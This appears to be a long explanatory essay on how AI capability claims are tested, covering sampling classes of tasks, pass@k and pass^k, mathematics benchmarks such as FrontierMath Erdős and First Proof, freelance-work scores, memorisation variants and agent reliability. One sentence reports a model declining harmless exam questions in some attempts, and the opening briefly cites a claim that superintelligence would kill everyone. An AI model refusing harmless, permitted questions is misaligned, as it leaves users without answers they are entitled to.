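But designs may not be independent, because a shared constraint can give all of them the same property. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no computer program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This limit applies to every AI that runs on an ordinary computer, even if there are 2^1,000,000,000 designs. The proof doesn't identify a program that no AI can judge, because for any one program, either an AI that always answers "it stops" or one that always answers "it runs forever" will be right.

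A shared constraint can also come from how developers build systems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the universal claim that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. This is consistent with the argument about the space of minds, because the claim covers only systems built in a certain way. To refute it, critics have to dispute that those methods lead to that result, rather than point to the number of possible designs.

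Existential claims about possible AIs are easier to support than universal ones, but they are little help in predicting how the AI that somebody builds will behave. "Some possible AI would be safe" and "some possible AI would kill everyone" can both be true, and neither gives the probability that the next system will be safe. Knowing the share of possible designs that are safe wouldn't give that probability either, because developers don't choose designs at random. Engineers might find a safe design by looking for it even if only one in a trillion were safe, and a training method might tend to produce unsafe designs even if 99% were safe.

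Yudkowsky concludes from the size of the design space that if most designs have a property people dislike, engineers may still be able to find an unusual one without it. That is a reason to search, but like the universal approximation theorem, it gives no method for finding what exists.

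## Fixing the class of cases before testing

Evaluators have to measure how often an existing system succeeds at a particular kind of task, because no theorem gives that rate. The result depends heavily on which tasks they count. In September and October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, 70% in First Proof's third round, and 14% in *OpenProblemBench* (2026), where no other system reached 8%.

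| Test | Class of cases | Who graded the answers | GPT-6 Astra's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 open conjectures, chosen for interest and difficulty | a proof checker | 3% |
| OpenProblemBench | 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics | language models | 14% |
| First Proof, third round | ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published | expert referees | 70% |

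All three rates can be correct, because they concern different classes of cases and different standards of success.

### The procedure and what each step prevents

A test of a rate claim takes five steps, and evaluators should put the first three on record before they run anything:

1. Name the class, precisely enough that a stranger could decide whether a given task belongs to it.
2. List every member of the class, or draw a sample by a stated rule.
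3. Fix the system, its tools, the budget, the number of attempts and the standard for success.
4. Run the system on every task on the list.
5. Report every result, including crashes, blank answers and cases the graders couldn't decide.

If evaluators skip the first step, they may not know what they are counting, because the same run can give several accurate counts. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran a proof-searching program on 353 formal statements drawn from Erdős problems. The program settled nine statements, which came from seven problems because some problems had several parts or variants. Only four of the seven problems were unambiguously solved.

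The same project shows why the second step matters. The 353 statements were the ones volunteers had already translated into Lean, which makes them a convenience sample. Volunteers may prefer problems that are short and easy to state, and those may be easier or harder to solve than the rest.

A convenience sample can mislead even when every result in it is correct. Suppose a class contains 900 routine tasks, of which a system solves 80%, and 100 hard ones, of which it solves 5%. The rate for the class is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5% = 72.5%. A tester who picks 50 tasks of each kind will get about 42.5%, and one who collects only hard tasks because they are more interesting will get about 5%. A random sample from the whole class avoids this. The tester can also keep the 50 of each kind and weight the two rates by their true shares of the class:

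r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares (0.9 and 0.1) and r₁ and r₂ the rates.

Nobody can draw a random sample of all open problems in mathematics, because nobody has a list of them. Testers have to use an existing list, such as Bloom's website of Erdős problems. A random sample from the website supports a claim about the problems listed there, but extending that claim to other mathematics requires a further argument.

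Without the third step, a tester can keep raising the budget on a stubborn task until the system succeeds, or switch to another system, and then report the success next to results that cost far less. The fourth and fifth steps guard against reporting bias. If evaluators leave some tasks out, readers can still work out the limits within which the rate must lie. Let n be the number of tasks in the class, k the number the system solved, and m the number with no result because nobody ran them or nobody graded the answers. Then

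k/n ≤ r ≤ (k + m)/n

Suppose a company tests a model on 20 of the 50 tasks in a class, the model solves 8, and the company reports a success rate of 40%. The rate for the whole class could be anywhere from 8/50 (16%) to 38/50 (76%). If the company skipped the tasks that looked hopeless, the true rate is probably near the bottom of that range.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI's benchmark of September 2026 follows this procedure closely. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website in August. He looked for those that seemed most interesting and difficult, and required that a solution, if a person had found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He set no upper limit on difficulty. When an entry contained several questions, he picked the one that best represented it, which was usually the hardest.

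The standard for success left no room for judgment. Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and a model has to prove either the statement or its negation. A program called Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the stored statement, uses no extra assumptions and passes Lean's own checks. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that Epoch AI had to write itself, because a mistranslated conjecture could make a correct proof worthless.

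Allowing either a proof or a disproof also keeps false conjectures solvable. Epoch AI's other benchmark of open problems asks for an object that a program can check, such as a particular graph. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of these problems are impossible because no such object exists, so a perfect system might score only 60%. In FrontierMath Erdős, the only impossible tasks would be conjectures that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

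Five models made one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access, but they could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures. Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

One of the two solutions was a disproof. Erdős and two colleagues had asked about infinite networks in which any finite part can be coloured with two colours, so that linked points always differ, after removing a very small number of links. They suspected that the whole network could still need infinitely many colours. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours always suffice if the number of removed links grows slowly enough. The other solution proved a conjecture about how many different primes divide the sums of pairs of numbers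 in a set.

#### A third solution that did not count

OpenAI had not published GPT-6 Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the software calculated the model's costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. The real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that the software stopped at "$300" had cost between $545 and $572.

Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost at the real prices and counted only the solutions under $300. This excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. That solution disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", and was probably the most newsworthy result of the run. Including it would have raised the score from 2 to 3 of 68, or from 2.9% to 4.4%, but would have given GPT-6 Astra a larger budget than the other four models had. Because the limit was already fixed, the evaluators did not have to decide whether such an impressive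 result deserved an exception.

The correction is imperfect because GPT-6 Astra could check its remaining budget during an attempt, and the display still showed about $140 left after it had actually spent $300. The model might have worked differently had it seen the correct figure.

#### Five solutions from extra attempts

Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once: the two from the benchmark run, the 1931 conjecture and two others. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or over $44,000 per solved conjecture, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run.

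"Five of 68" combines five existential claims, each of the form "at least one attempt at this conjecture worked." Comparing 5/68, or 7%, with the other models' 0% would be unfair because those models had no extra attempts. The number of attempts also varied by conjecture, partly because technical failures cut some short. Adamczewski and Bloom report the five separately and warn against reading them as a benchmark score. They also report the failures. GPT-6 Astra never solved 63 of the conjectures, and it made between two and five complete attempts at each of 56 of those, for a total of 172.

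The extra attempts were still worth publishing. They settled two further conjectures, and they suggest that spending more solves more.

#### What the 68 conjectures represent

AI systems had been working through the problems on Bloom's website for months before he made his selection, and he chose only from those still unsolved. This excluded three famous problems that AI had already solved, including the unit distance conjecture. The 3% is therefore the rate for the difficult problems that remained, and the rate for all the problems that were open a year earlier would have been higher.

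Bloom describes the selection as personal and expects other mathematicians would have chosen differently. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. He thinks it possible but unlikely that one new idea could settle all seven. A model that found that idea would gain about 10 percentage points from a single discovery.

### Google DeepMind's 700 Erdős problems

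A large and well-documented list of cases does not always produce a success rate. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research program built on its Gemini model, on all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's website. The run took a week in December 2025. The team did not have enough experts to read every answer, so it filtered them in stages:

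1. Aletheia's own checker, also a language model, passed 212 answers as possibly correct.
2. Mathematicians could not classify 12 of these as right or wrong, which left 200.
3. Of the 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct.
4. Of the 63, 50 answered a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, and often a trivial one.
5. The remaining 13 answered the intended question.

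Dividing 13 by 700 gives only a lower bound on the success rate, 1.9%, because nobody reports having graded the 488 answers the checker rejected. Some of them may have been correct, since a checker that passed 137 flawed answers may also have rejected sound ones. With 500 answers ungraded or undecided, the rate could in principle be as high as 513/700 (73%). A rate that high is very implausible, but the team could have narrowed the range by grading a random sample of the rejected answers. If 1% of the 488 were correct, for example, the total would rise from 13 to about 18.

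The 13 also include different kinds of result. In five cases Aletheia found a published solution, and in three others it worked out a solution that people later found in the literature. Only five solutions seemed new, and three of those solved just one part of a multi-part problem.

| Ratio | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 63/200 | 31.5% | graded answers that were technically correct |
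| 13/200 | 6.5% | graded answers that dealt with the intended problem |
| 13/700 | 1.9% | the lowest possible rate for the same result on the whole list |
| 5/700 | 0.7% | problems with an apparently new solution to at least one part |
| 2/700 | 0.3% | problems with an apparently new and complete solution |

Feng and colleagues give percentages only for the 200 graded answers, but readers are likely to divide by 700. The first two ratios help someone decide whether to read the program's output. At 6.5%, an expert has to examine about 15 answers that passed the automatic check to find one worth having.

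The class was also uncertain. At least eight of the 700 "open" problems already had solutions, and many others had flawed or ambiguous statements. In one case Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem exactly as Erdős had published it, and experts then found that his wording was wrong. The team discovered such faults only by studying the answers, and says that searching the literature and working out what Erdős meant took longer than checking the proofs. Before that search, nine solutions appeared to be new. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives the number as four.

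First Proof avoids most of these difficulties because its contributors have already solved the problems. They know that each one has an answer, and they can explain what it means.

### Four scores from First Proof's second round

The four systems in First Proof's June round together passed seven of the ten problems, but no single system passed all seven. Abouzaid and colleagues published the editors' decision on each solution, along with the computing costs, and the scores below are based on those decisions.

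| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost for all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Getting all seven solutions would have taken at least two runs, ProofCouncil's and one other. ChatGPT alone produced five of them for $117. The UCLA program, which used the same underlying model, also passed five but cost about 41 times as much.

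ProofCouncil crashed on one of the ten problems, and its score depends on how evaluators treat that crash. If the crash counts as a failure, ProofCouncil passed 6 of 10 and GPT-5.5 Pro passed 5. The developers' paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026), leaves the problem out and compares 6 of 9 with 4 of 9. This doubles ProofCouncil's lead from one problem to two, because GPT-5.5 Pro had passed the omitted problem. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed it too, which would have made the scores 7 and 5. Each treatment is defensible, and evaluators would find it hard to choose impartially after seeing the results. They could avoid that choice by setting a rule in advance, such as "a crash counts as a failure unless a rerun succeeds within the time limit".

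The choice of problems may have put Momus at a disadvantage compared with the other systems. Before the test, First Proof had contributors try their problems on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of those models solved any of the ten problems on the final list. GPT-5.5 Pro was not among them, because First Proof could not get access to it on terms that kept the problems private. Momus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had failed on every problem, at least in a short attempt, while the other three systems ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which nobody had tried on these problems. Momus's developers also reported timeouts that had corrupted parts of its run. Its score of 1 is therefore weak evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro is much worse at mathematics than GPT-5.5 Pro.

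#### Comparing rounds

ProofCouncil solved six problems in June and nine in October. But the October problems were new, so the program may have improved, the problems may have been easier for it, or both. Running the June version on the October problems would separate the two explanations.

A blank answer raises the same question as a crash. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the October scores of the two systems that came between GPT-6 Astra and Humanize. MerLean solved four of the ten problems. Siege, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and left five blank, so it solved 30% of all the problems but 60% of the five it answered. The first figure matters to someone with ten problems to solve, and the second to someone deciding whether to trust an answer Siege gives.

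The same paper tested another system, Ansatz, on the same ten October problems. A language model graded the results by comparing them with the published answers, and no one reviewed the proofs. A system can give the right answer with a flawed proof, so Ansatz's scores don't belong in a ranking with the other five.

### A count of solved problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post from early December 2026, opens with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many of the top 100 have been resolved. Mathematicians had resolved 32 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any one year was four.

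This is much better evidence than a company's list of its own successes, because a problem's place in the ranking does not depend on whether AI solved it. It strongly supports the claim that mathematics is changing faster than before. But the 32% includes every problem that anyone resolved, with any system, at any cost and after any number of attempts, so it is not any system's success rate. The remaining problems may include some that every company has tried thousands of times and some that nobody has tried.

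The 32% therefore doesn't conflict with GPT-6 Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. The 32% covers what all mathematicians and all systems achieved in six months on a list that included the problems they solved. The 3% is the result for one model, with one attempt and $300 per problem, on a list that left out everything already solved.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of papers that report AI-assisted work on open problems, similarly treats its records as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count of the problems AI has solved. A survey like this can show which fields and models appear most often, but papers seldom record the problems on which their authors made no progress.

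### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) applies the same procedure to paid work. It contains 240 projects that freelancers completed in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, each with the client's instructions, the files and the finished work. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

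The best agent in the first test succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Because the class of projects stayed the same, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% shows that the systems improved, which two separate collections of impressive examples could not show.

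Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require a worker to talk with the client or cooperate with a team, and those take up much of an ordinary working week, so the 41% score does not mean that AI can now do 41% of remote work. The score also gives each project equal weight. A system that completed forty projects worth $100 each and failed on sixty worth $1,000 each would score 40% but earn only about 6% of the money.

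### Whether the test measures what the claim is about

Evaluators can follow all five steps and still draw the wrong conclusion if they test a different class of cases from the one their claim is about. Psychologists distinguish between construct validity (whether a test's score measures the ability it is supposed to measure) and external validity (whether its results hold for other tasks and conditions).

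For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks aimed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear or generally accepted definition. A developer who hasn't defined "reasoning" can't show that the test questions represent it. About 27% of the benchmarks relied on convenience samples, meaning material chosen because it was easy to obtain. The review illustrates the problem with questions taken from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such exams use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show how well a model handles awkward numbers.

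FrontierMath Erdős defines success exactly, but its construct validity is open to question. A model might find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument uses standard theorems that Lean's library lacks and the model would have to prove them first. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that the scores may therefore substantially underestimate mathematical ability. The 3% is a sound measure of how often GPT-6 Astra solves these conjectures in Lean for $300, but it probably underestimates how often the model can find the key idea.

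First Proof's referees accept ordinary written proofs, which removes that problem but requires human judgment. Both tests also cover only part of what mathematicians do, so neither can support a claim about mathematical research as a whole. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often harder than answering it.

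*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers by Salaudeen and colleagues, reduces checking a claim to three questions: what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. The table applies these questions to results from this section.

| Claim | What the evaluators tested | Match |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system can solve an open Erdős problem without human help. | 68 conjectures, with computer-checked proofs | yes, two cases prove it |
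| GPT-6 Astra solves about 3% of open problems in mathematics. | 68 conjectures, mostly in Erdős's and Bloom's favourite fields | no, the class is too narrow |
| Claude Fable 5.2 could replace 41% of freelancers. | single projects with fixed instructions | no, freelancers also find clients, negotiate and revise |

A claim with this mismatch may still be true, but it needs more evidence. The most direct way to get it is to test a second class of cases, closer to the one in the claim. A design studio that wants to know whether the Remote Labor Index applies to its own work can draw 50 of last year's jobs at random, remove the finished designs, and give the instructions to the system it is considering buying. Its usual reviewers can then grade the results without knowing which designs came from the system. If the system's rate on these jobs is far below 41%, the published score was a poor guide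 to the studio's work, even if Mazeika and colleagues built the index carefully.

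## Repeating and varying each case

One attempt at a task can't show whether the system would succeed again, or would succeed if the task were worded differently. Evaluators can find out by repeating each task and by adding variants, which are versions of the task that need the same skill and are about as hard.

### Some attempts and all attempts

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, has a stricter counterpart: pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and

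pass^k = p^k

| Success rate per attempt | At least 1 of 4 | All 4 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 19% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96% | 85% |

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, rises as k grows, while pass^k, the probability that all k succeed, falls. Pass@k matters most when a computer can check every answer, and pass^k matters most when a company lets a system answer customers without supervision.

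Testers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from the results. If c of n attempts were correct, they work out what would happen if someone picked k of those n attempts at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the six attempts include a correct one. Its pass^4 is 5/15, or one third, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four attempts avoid the wrong answer. If the model does equally well on each of four variants of the question, the estimated probability that it gets all of them right four times each is (1/3)⁴ = 1/81, or about 1%. A company could report 83%, 100% or 1% for these 24 answers, 20 of which are correct.

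A simpler method estimates pass^4 by raising the observed success rate to the fourth power, so five correct answers in six attempts give (5/6)⁴, or 48%. This method's estimates are too high on average. If the true success rate is 5/6, the true pass^4 is 48%, but the simpler method averages about 57% over many sets of six attempts, while the counting method averages 48%. However, the counting method's result for a single question varies widely, since six correct answers give 100%, five give 33% and four give 7%. Testers therefore need to average over many questions.

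Pass^k also distinguishes between systems with the same average. Suppose two systems each answer 90% of a test correctly. One always fails the same tenth of the questions, so its pass^4 is 90%. The other has a 10% chance of failing each question, so its pass^4 is 66%. A user can learn to avoid the kinds of questions the first system fails, but has to check everything the second one produces.

### Humanity's First Exam

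*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated attempts with variants. Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question, called the seed, and three variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools. From those answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all 16 attempts in a family right if it tried each question four times.

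The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on the 16-attempt measure. The table shows these five models and two others, with separate 16-attempt scores for mathematical and visual questions.

| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts | All 16, mathematics and algorithms | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
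| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been scattered at random, a 97.8% success rate would have produced a 16-attempt score of about 70%. Its actual score was much higher because it mostly failed the same few questions every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

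Kelly and colleagues argue that the models rarely lack the underlying ability, because nearly every model solved at least one question in nearly every family. That standard is very low, since a model that guessed correctly one time in five would get at least one of 16 attempts right 97% of the time. The pattern of failures is stronger evidence for their claim. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time.

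#### Pictures and text

Most of the failures were on visual questions. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the 16-attempt measure for text-only families, and between 64% and 89% for families with pictures. The gap between the two kinds of family was 8 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Two language models classified the errors and attributed 72% and 73% of them to visual perception.

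More reasoning helped mainly with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its 16-attempt score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

Vision was easier than mathematics and algorithms for people but harder for the models. On the 315 seed questions from which the researchers chose the final 136, people were right 84% of the time on vision and 76% on mathematics and algorithms. On the final seeds, the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and algorithms. An evaluator who uses people's error rates to decide which questions are easy will therefore misjudge which are easy for a model.

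#### What the scores represent

The researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts, and they filtered the variants in a similar way with seven models. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. If one everyday question in 20 were as tricky as these, and a model answered all the others correctly, a 3% error rate on the tricky questions would mean 0.15% overall.

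Sixteen of the 18 models appeared after the researchers had finished collecting questions, which made the filter less unfair to these newer models. But they may share weaknesses with the older models that the researchers used as a filter.

Four people answered each of the 136 seeds once, without calculators or other aids, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. The researchers had already removed questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. Before they removed any questions, the figure was 80.3%.

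The five best models scored above 90.8% on single attempts, though their scores also cover the variants. Nobody knows how people would do on the 16-attempt measure, because the people tested saw only the seeds and answered each one once. A person with a 90.8% chance on each question would answer one seed and three variants all correctly 68% of the time, assuming independent errors. The exam therefore shows that the models are inconsistent on easy questions, but not that people are more consistent.

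The order of the best models is also uncertain. With 136 families, the top four models' 16-attempt scores have margins of error of 4 to 6 percentage points. The ranking also depends on how refusals are counted. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6% of attempts, and counting these refusals as correct would raise its score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures because the questions were harmless.

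### Skills and memorised answers

Changing a test so that the original answers are wrong can reveal that a model has memorised them. Repeating the original test won't reveal this, because a memorised answer may be correct every time.

The best-known example comes from tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In one standard test for children, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it, and reads the label. A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sam expects chocolate.

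In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models could solve most stories of this kind, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them without anyone intending it. Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, soon responded by making small changes to the stories. In one, the bag was made of transparent plastic, so Sam could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed the bag contained chocolate. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. They refute the claim that a model can solve every story of this kind, but they don't show how often it fails.

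Kosinski's final paper, published in 2024, used a stricter test. Each of its 40 tasks had eight stories, including ones in which the character knew the truth and versions with the contents and label swapped. A model had to get all eight right to pass, so one that always named the label would fail. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. A model that got each story right about 96% of the time would have the same pass rate if its errors were independent. The result counters the simplest version of the objection that GPT-4 had memorised the answers, although a model could still learn a pattern that works for all eight stories without representing what the character believes.

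#### GSM-Symbolic

In October 2024, Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* tested language models for memorisation in arithmetic. It turned questions from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school word problems, into templates, and a program changed the names and numbers to produce many versions of each question. Most models' scores varied from one set of versions to another and fell when the numbers changed.

The researchers also added details that made no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details lowered scores by up to 65%, though the stronger models lost much less.

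The researchers concluded that the models were copying patterns of reasoning from their training data. But some of the failures have other explanations. A pupil who assumes that every number in a school problem is there for a reason might also subtract the five kiwis, without having memorised anything.

#### Newer models

Models still make the same kind of mistake, but the evidence from Humanity's First Exam suggests that it now explains only a small share of their errors. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model had accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail. That is about 440 of the 58,752 attempts, or 0.8%. Most of the attempts did not involve a famous puzzle, so the error rate on altered puzzles must be higher.

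The 12 best models also scored about the same on seeds and variants, with pass^4 differences of at most 4.5 percentage points. This is weak evidence about memorisation, however, because the researchers wrote new seeds for the exam, which no model should have seen in training. To measure memorisation, a tester has to compare a published question with fresh variants of it.

### Variants that change the difficulty

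A lower score on the variants is evidence of memorisation only if the variants are as hard as the originals. A tester who changes 20 + 30 to 4,871 + 2,968 still tests addition but makes an error more likely. Other changes add a step, make the question ambiguous, or change the correct answer so that it no longer matches the answer key.

One way to check is to have people try both versions. The part of the drop that greater difficulty doesn't explain is roughly

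(model's score on originals − model's score on variants) − (people's score on originals − people's score on variants)

Suppose a model's score falls from 95% on the original questions to 80% on the variants, while people who have never seen either version fall from 90% to 85%. The variants seem to be about 5 percentage points harder, which leaves 10 points of the model's 15-point drop unexplained. This estimate is rough because some changes, such as replacing a text description with a picture, can make a question harder for models but not for people. Testers can also compare the model with newer or older ones that they know haven't trained on the originals.

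Checking variants takes a lot of work. After an audit, Kelly and colleagues removed 115 of the 251 families that people had found easy enough. Some had variants that changed the task, and others had ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or grading problems. They then dropped one variant from each remaining family, choosing one the audit had flagged if there was one.

Small differences remained. In one family, the seed shows coloured letters, and the task is to name the colour of the second letter in every word. In a variant, it is the second consonant instead, so the reader also has to tell consonants from vowels. Most people can do this easily, but it adds another chance to make a mistake.

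In another family, about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but made only 11 errors on the other three questions combined. The variant had passed the audit, so it may have exposed a real weakness that the models share. It may also be harder in a way that the auditors missed. People tried only the seeds, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

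A faulty variant lowers the 16-attempt score more than it lowers an ordinary average. If a model always fails one of the four questions in a family, its score for the family is zero, even if it answers the other three perfectly. In an exam with 136 families, one such question lowers the model's score by 0.7 percentage points on the 16-attempt measure, but by less than 0.2 on single attempts.

### Reliability over longer tasks

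Humanity's First Exam asks for single answers. AI agents carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser, so they have more opportunities to behave differently from one attempt to the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured these differences with 12 metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same results, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
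- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds after a rewording, a tool failure or a change in data format.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

The Princeton researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require researching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent tried every task five times. It also tried five rewordings of each task, and versions in which tools failed at random.

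Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a very small one on GAIA. Agents usually handled failed tools and changed formats, but some did noticeably worse after a simple rewording. Newer models' confidence matched their overall success rate more closely. On GAIA, though, it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a user could not rely on it to decide which answers to check.

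#### Consistent failure

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the researchers score consistency. If p is the share of an agent's attempts at a task that succeed, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the overall figure is the average over all tasks. With five attempts, the possible scores are:

| Successes out of 5 | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
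| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score. If a newer model solves the same task in three attempts out of five, its accuracy rises from 0% to 60% and its consistency falls from 1 to 0.04. Some of the lag could come from models starting to solve hard tasks occasionally. This may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

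The researchers chose this formula to separate consistency from ability. Knowing that an agent always fails a task is useful, because users can avoid giving it that task. But pass^k is the better measure for someone who wants to know whether an agent will get a job right every time, because it is 0% for a task the agent always fails. The formula can't explain the whole lag, because consistency is only one of three equally weighted parts of the overall reliability score, along with robustness and predictability.

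The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one surrounding program for each, and companies have since released stronger models. On the short questions of Humanity's First Exam, the 16-attempt score rose from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, so consistency can improve quickly between versions. These scores don't show whether it has improved as much on long tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent must be depends on who checks its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a programmer who reviews its code. The same agent would be unacceptable if it issued refunds with nobody checking them.

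### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how success changes with task length. It gives agents software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people do.

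METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls, the predicted probability of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025). Those two figures determine the whole curve, which predicts the agent's success at other task lengths.

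| Predicted success rate | Length of task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 99% | about half a minute |

The last row extrapolates far beyond what METR's tasks can confirm, but it shows how much a headline depends on the chosen success rate. The same results can be reported as "GPT-5 can do two-hour tasks" or as "GPT-5 can do 25-minute tasks".

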